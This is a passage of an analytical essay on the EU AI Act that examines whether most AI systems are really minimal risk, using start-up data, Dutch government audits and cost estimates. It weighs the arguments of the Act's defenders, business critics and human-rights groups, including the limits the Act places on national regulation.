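A larger difficulty is that the appliedAI Institute for Europe graded each firm by its riskiest use, so a company with three minimal-risk products and one tool for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk. The 2,451 uses average about four per firm. Suppose every firm has exactly four uses, and each use independently has a 7% chance of being high-risk. The chance that a firm has no high-risk use is then 0.93⁴, or about 75%. The other 25% of firms would count as high-risk, the same share the institute found, even though only 7% of uses are high-risk. That 7% is within the Commission's range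 of 5% to 15%.

In reality, the uses within a firm tend to resemble each other. A company that sells software for ranking applicants may well also sell software for scoring their interviews. If all four of a firm's uses always belonged to the same class, then 25% of firms having a high-risk use would mean that 25% of uses were high-risk. If the uses came in two pairs, with both uses in a pair always in the same class, the share would be about 13%. At the other extreme, if every high-risk firm had only one high-risk use, it would be about 6%.

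The same arithmetic applies to the minimal-risk tier, because a firm counts as low-risk only if all its uses are. If each firm had four independent uses, about 83% of uses would have to be minimal risk for 48% of firms to be low-risk. If all the uses within each firm had the same risk level, the figure would be 48%. The 2026 study is therefore compatible with both a minimal-risk share close to the help desk's 85% and one below half.

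The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups". The institute's published percentages don't establish this, because they are shares of firms, while the Commission estimated a share of applications. The institute classified each use individually, so a breakdown by use would show whether the estimate holds for these companies.

### What should count as one system

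Counting products gives a spam filter that runs in millions of mailboxes the same weight as a recruitment tool with one customer. The Commission's claim is probably strongest if installations are counted instead, because spam filters, spelling correction and photo sorting run on so many devices. But popular chatbots also have very many users, and they are subject to transparency duties.

A count of installations also depends on what counts as one system. The supporting study of 2021 noted that "an integrated AI product may consist of many AI systems". If a phone has 20 minimal-risk AI features and one chatbot, and each counts as a separate system, about 95% of the phone's AI systems are minimal risk, but every such phone contains a system subject to transparency duties.

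The minimal-risk share of AI may be smaller when measured by money rather than by number of systems. The 2021 study could use the same 10% for systems and for investment only because it assumed that every system costs the same. If high-risk systems make up 10% of systems but cost three times as much as the others, they account for 25% of spending. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's start-up data, low-risk firms had raised €5.66 million on average, compared with €7.16 million for high-risk firms and €8.73 million for those with transparency duties. The low-risk firms' share of the money is therefore probably smaller than their share of the firms, although a few very well-funded companies account for much of the averages.

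For someone worried about harm, the number of people affected matters more than any of these. In 2021, the European Commission explained that it did not exempt small firms from the high-risk rules because a small company can affect "millions of citizens". A single system that a benefits agency uses to assess claims may affect more people than hundreds of factory tools. The shares of people affected by each risk category can also add up to more than 100%, because the same person can use a spam filter and be rejected by a CV-sorting program.

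Researchers can also survey people who build and use AI at work, but the available samples are tiny. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of 15 professionals. Eleven worked on projects that the AI Act affects, and five worked in high-risk contexts. People with no regulated projects had less reason to answer.

In the public sector, auditors have tried to list every AI system. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 Dutch government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 120 were in use at the time, according to the full Dutch version, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. NL Times (2024) reported that where the organisations had assessed the risks, they usually considered them minimal and rated a smaller share of projects high-risk.

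This partly supports the Commission's claim, but the organisations judged for themselves which systems were minimal risk, and they had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that the organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk.

Public registers are even less complete. Only 5% of the systems in the Dutch audit appeared in the national algorithm register. Peljto and colleagues cite research finding that the Amsterdam and Helsinki city registers mostly listed uncontroversial municipal uses and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection. A sample drawn from such a register would probably overstate the share of minimal-risk systems.

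The EU's database will not provide the missing number either, because nobody has to register minimal-risk systems in it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the database should show roughly how many high-risk systems there are, but not what fraction of all AI systems they make up. A new version of the 2020 company survey could help to estimate that fraction, at least for businesses, if it included a question about what each system is for.

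## How defenders and critics use the claim

Nobody has measured the share of AI systems that are minimal risk, but all sides of the debate about the AI Act rely on assumptions about it. The Act's defenders cite a large minimal-risk share as evidence that the law imposes a light burden. Business-side critics think the Commission underestimated the high-risk share, and want the law narrowed or delayed. Human-rights groups and some legal scholars agree that the Act leaves most AI alone, and object to it for that reason.

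### The case that the burden is narrow

The defenders' argument is short:

1. The Act imposes duties only on risky uses of AI.
2. Most AI systems have no risky use.
3. The Act therefore burdens few systems and few companies.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission applied this reasoning to small and medium-sized companies. It wrote that the vast majority "would not be affected at all" because only high-risk applications would have obligations. It also expected these companies to gain legal certainty, since they "could be sure" that their products were not high-risk. The Commission makes the same argument in *Scope and objectives*, a questions-and-answers page that dates from after the Omnibus proposal of November 2025. It calls high-risk systems "a limited number" and says that only existing law applies to the majority of systems. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur takes a similar view.

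The statement about small companies was too strong even in 2021, because the draft Act already contained disclosure duties for chatbots and deep fakes. Those duties would have applied to a start-up whose only product was a chatbot. The argument still holds if "no duties" is weakened to "no heavy duties".

A company also has to classify its system before it knows that the system is exempt. This takes minutes for a spam filter. But the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify one product that tracks people's movements on video for sports clubs and medical clinics, because it was unclear whether the software could also identify individuals. The institute found that reliable classification takes both legal and technical expertise, and it warned start-ups that changing a product can change its classification. Some companies will pay for this work and learn that they have no duties. The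 Commission's total for compliance costs left out this expense because it covered only high-risk applications.

Even if few systems are high-risk, the cost of compliance may not be small. The impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body had to check it. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes a much larger figure from the study that the Commission ordered to support the assessment: €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product.

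Suppose 100 companies each spend €170,000 on one AI system, and ten of the systems are high-risk. If compliance costs €6,500 per high-risk system, those ten companies pay €65,000 in total, or about 0.4% of the €17 million that all 100 invest. If it costs €216,000 per system, they pay €2.16 million, or about 13%, although the high-risk share is still 10%.

When companies and the US government criticised the Act in 2025 and 2026, the Commission's reported replies mostly relied on arguments other than the "minimal risk" claim. In July 2025, after some companies and several EU countries called for a pause, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the law had fixed deadlines and "There is no pause", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). In September another official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an overall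 moratorium was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). By November Regnier acknowledged concerns from industry and member states, but added that it was not for a third country to decide EU rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a Politico report in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, responded to American opposition by arguing that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

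The minimal-risk claim would not have been much use in these exchanges, because telling a company that spam filters are exempt does not address its worries about the rules for its own medical software.

### The case that the high-risk share is too low

In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), the German MEP Axel Voss asked Parliament's lead committees to commission a substitute assessment. He argued that the Commission had assumed 10% of AI systems were high-risk, although the true share was unknown and the sectors covered by the high-risk rules made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He also thought the Commission had underestimated the cost per system. He asked whether lawmakers should reduce the number of high-risk areas if more systems were high-risk than the Commission had stated.

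The 35% figure is the combined economic output of whole sectors, and most AI in a sector may be harmless. An electricity company can use AI to forecast demand, sort invoices, answer emails and protect the grid, and only the last of these might be high-risk. If companies use AI in proportion to their output and only those sectors have high-risk systems, the Commission's range of 5% to 15% would mean that between 14% and 43% of the AI in those sectors is high-risk, which is not obviously too low. The 35% figure is also not an upper limit, because companies in every sector recruit staff, and software for ranking applicants is high-risk in all of them.

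Voss also blamed an "expansive definition of high-risk AI systems" in Article 3(1) and Annex I of the draft, which could cover basic software tools. But those provisions defined AI systems in general. A broad definition could bring more software under the high-risk rules, but it would also add many harmless tools to the total, so it might well have lowered the share of systems classed as high-risk.

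Shortening the high-risk list makes sense if the rules cost more per system than they are worth. The share of systems that are high-risk has little bearing on that, so even a correct estimate of a larger share would not show that the list should be shorter. If hospitals buy twice as many diagnostic systems as the Commission expected, the cost of regulating them roughly doubles, but so does the number of patients the rules protect. Businesses therefore have a better case when they concentrate on cost.

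The main dispute about cost is whether to count quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. Ben Mueller wrote a cost study of the Act for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller's estimate included the hundreds of thousands of euros it costs to set up such a system, which the Commission's estimate left out. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already have one, so counting it would be "misleading".

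That reply is convincing for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality management system (QMS) anyway, but much less so for a new company selling CV-sorting software. The Commission's own supporting study, in a passage Voss quotes, found smaller companies "less likely to have a QMS in place already" and warned that the one-off expense might keep newcomers out of high-risk AI.

Voss put the set-up cost at €400,000 or more, and calculated that it would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. But the impact assessment put the average value added of such a company at €174,000 a year. Value added is not turnover, but Voss's example is clearly far larger than the average company, for which €400,000 would be more than two years of value added. Using the smaller figure strengthens his point for small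 companies that build high-risk AI, although the average small company builds none.

Evidence from investors is also inconclusive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that start-up funding did not yet reflect compliance costs, but its funding data dates from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force.

In response to a high-risk share above the Commission's range, the institute recommended more support for start-ups, better-equipped authorities, and fines only as a last resort, rather than a shorter high-risk list. It also asked the EU to delay the high-risk rules and the transparency duties so that companies would have time to apply the technical standards and the code of practice on transparency.

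Lawmakers granted half of this request. They postponed the high-risk rules, but the transparency duties took effect in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The European Commission had justified the delay on the grounds that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, had missed their August 2025 deadline for standards explaining how to comply. That is a good reason for delay whether 5% or 25% of systems are high-risk. It also fits Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which favours clearer requirements and consistent procedures over deregulation.

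### The case that the label reflects politics

On the day the Commission proposed the Act, the digital-rights organisation Access Now objected in *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems* (2021) that the proposal fell short of the minimum needed to safeguard human rights. Critics argue that the Act applies safeguards to uses on a list, and that lawmakers drew up this list by political negotiation, so a system's absence from it does not show that the system is safe.

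Annex III, for example, covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. Software that charges some drivers far more than others can therefore be minimal risk, even if a driver who cannot afford cover loses the means to get to work. There may be good reasons to treat health insurance as more sensitive, but "minimal" is an odd word for the risk from car insurance pricing.

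Some legal scholars doubt that the Act is truly risk-based. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultation. The Act contains criteria for changing the high-risk list, but lawmakers did not explain how they had used such criteria to choose the original high-risk areas. The Act also gives little weight to benefits. The Commission must consider them when it adds a use to the list, but only as one factor among many. EU medical device law, by contrast, expressly accepts some risks if the benefits outweigh them.

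Criticism of the Act's fixed list of high-risk uses supports both defenders and critics of the claim. The list leaves out some dangerous systems, as human-rights groups complain, but it also covers harmless ones. For example, a tool that finds duplicate job applications falls within a listed area, so its provider has to show that it qualifies for an exemption.

Gasiola and colleagues offer the best defence of the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. They argue that lawmakers had to consider the burden of regulation and also weigh a system's possible harm against its purpose, which is a political judgement but need not be arbitrary. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work has medical and safety exceptions because those purposes can justify a greater intrusion. Courts also rank competing rights without giving them a monetary value, and Annex III can be read as a similar ranking.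 This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that lawmakers classified each use correctly.

The same paper also explains how a harmful system could look harmless, because the probability of harm depends on what one counts. If one recommendation in ten million contributes to a user's mental illness, the risk from a single recommendation is negligible, but a platform that makes a billion recommendations a day would contribute to 100 cases daily. The Act does not specify whether to measure risk per recommendation or across the whole platform.

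This matters most where companies assess themselves. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the method that gives the lowest risk. For instance, it could collect little data and treat a harm it has never observed as impossible. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses and the provider tests 200 uses, it has about an 82% chance of seeing no fault. A provider that wants to exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules has an incentive to stop testing at that point.

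### Whether countries can regulate what the Act leaves free

If the Act's list of high-risk uses is too short, a national government might want to write its own rules for, say, car-insurance software. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) doubted that it could do so. The draft set "harmonised rules" for selling and using all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Where EU law fully harmonises a field, governments may not add stricter rules and must admit products that comply. The Act demands almost nothing of minimal-risk systems, so they comply automatically, and a government may be unable to restrict them. EU product laws of this type do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements.

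Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were most confident about rules on selling AI. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would have to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties and get the Commission's approval. They were less certain about rules on using AI. In a case brought by Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice had let countries add some tobacco packaging rules because the directive harmonised only "certain" aspects and expressly let them go further. The draft AI Act had no equivalent wording for AI as a whole, so even existing French transparency rules for public-sector algorithms were in doubt. If the Act harmonised only part of the field, companies could still challenge national limits as barriers to trade.

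Some critics described a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which have detailed rules, and all others, which have practically none. On this reading, the Act could deregulate more than it regulates.

Lawmakers answered part of this objection before they adopted the Act. Article 2(11) lets countries keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, but the wider concern remains. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, concludes that the Act removes almost all AI policy from national governments' control but places real duties on only a small part of the systems it covers. The article presents this as deliberate, because it sees the law's real purpose as preventing 27 different sets of national rules.

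Italy's experience shows that the minimal-risk category can restrict governments as well as leave companies free. Italy's draft AI law restricted the use of AI in the learned professions, including systems that are not high-risk. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* reports that the Commission, in an opinion of 5 November 2024, called for the removal of the restrictions on those systems. The law that took effect in October 2025 contains a clause against imposing obligations beyond those in EU law, which Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* traces to the Commission's scrutiny. The Commission's opinion is not a court judgment, so whether the AI Act rules out such national restrictions is still an open legal question.

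Defenders of harmonisation usually argue that different national rules would divide the single market. The Commission argued in 2021 that small companies would suffer most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of adapting to each country's rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted this reasoning for high-risk systems, whose requirements may be complex. They found it much harder to justify stopping countries from acting where the EU had set almost no rules.

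### Other laws and later additions

Defenders reply that minimal-risk systems are still subject to other EU laws. The Act's preamble, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes the Act as complementary to other laws, such as those on employment and product safety, and preserves people's existing rights to compensation. The driver with the expensive insurance quote may have a claim under data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention and meaningful information when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. But if an employee approves the price, that right may not apply. The AI Act's own right to an explanation doesn't help the driver, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

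The reply was also stronger in 2021 than it is now. At that time, the Commission planned the AI Act as part of a package that would include new liability rules, and in 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. It has since dropped the proposal. According to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a reposted news report, Virkkunen said the EU did so to cut red tape and become more competitive. Consumers can still sue under older law, but without the help the directive was meant to give.

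Defenders also point out that the high-risk list can grow. The European Commission reviews it every year and can add uses within the eight existing areas without a new law. If car-insurance software turned out to do serious harm, the Commission could propose to list it, but would need evidence that the software was at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Act provides little such evidence because its duties to register systems and report serious incidents will apply to providers of high-risk systems, not minimal-risk ones. The Commission would have to learn of the harm from researchers, journalists or complaints under other laws.
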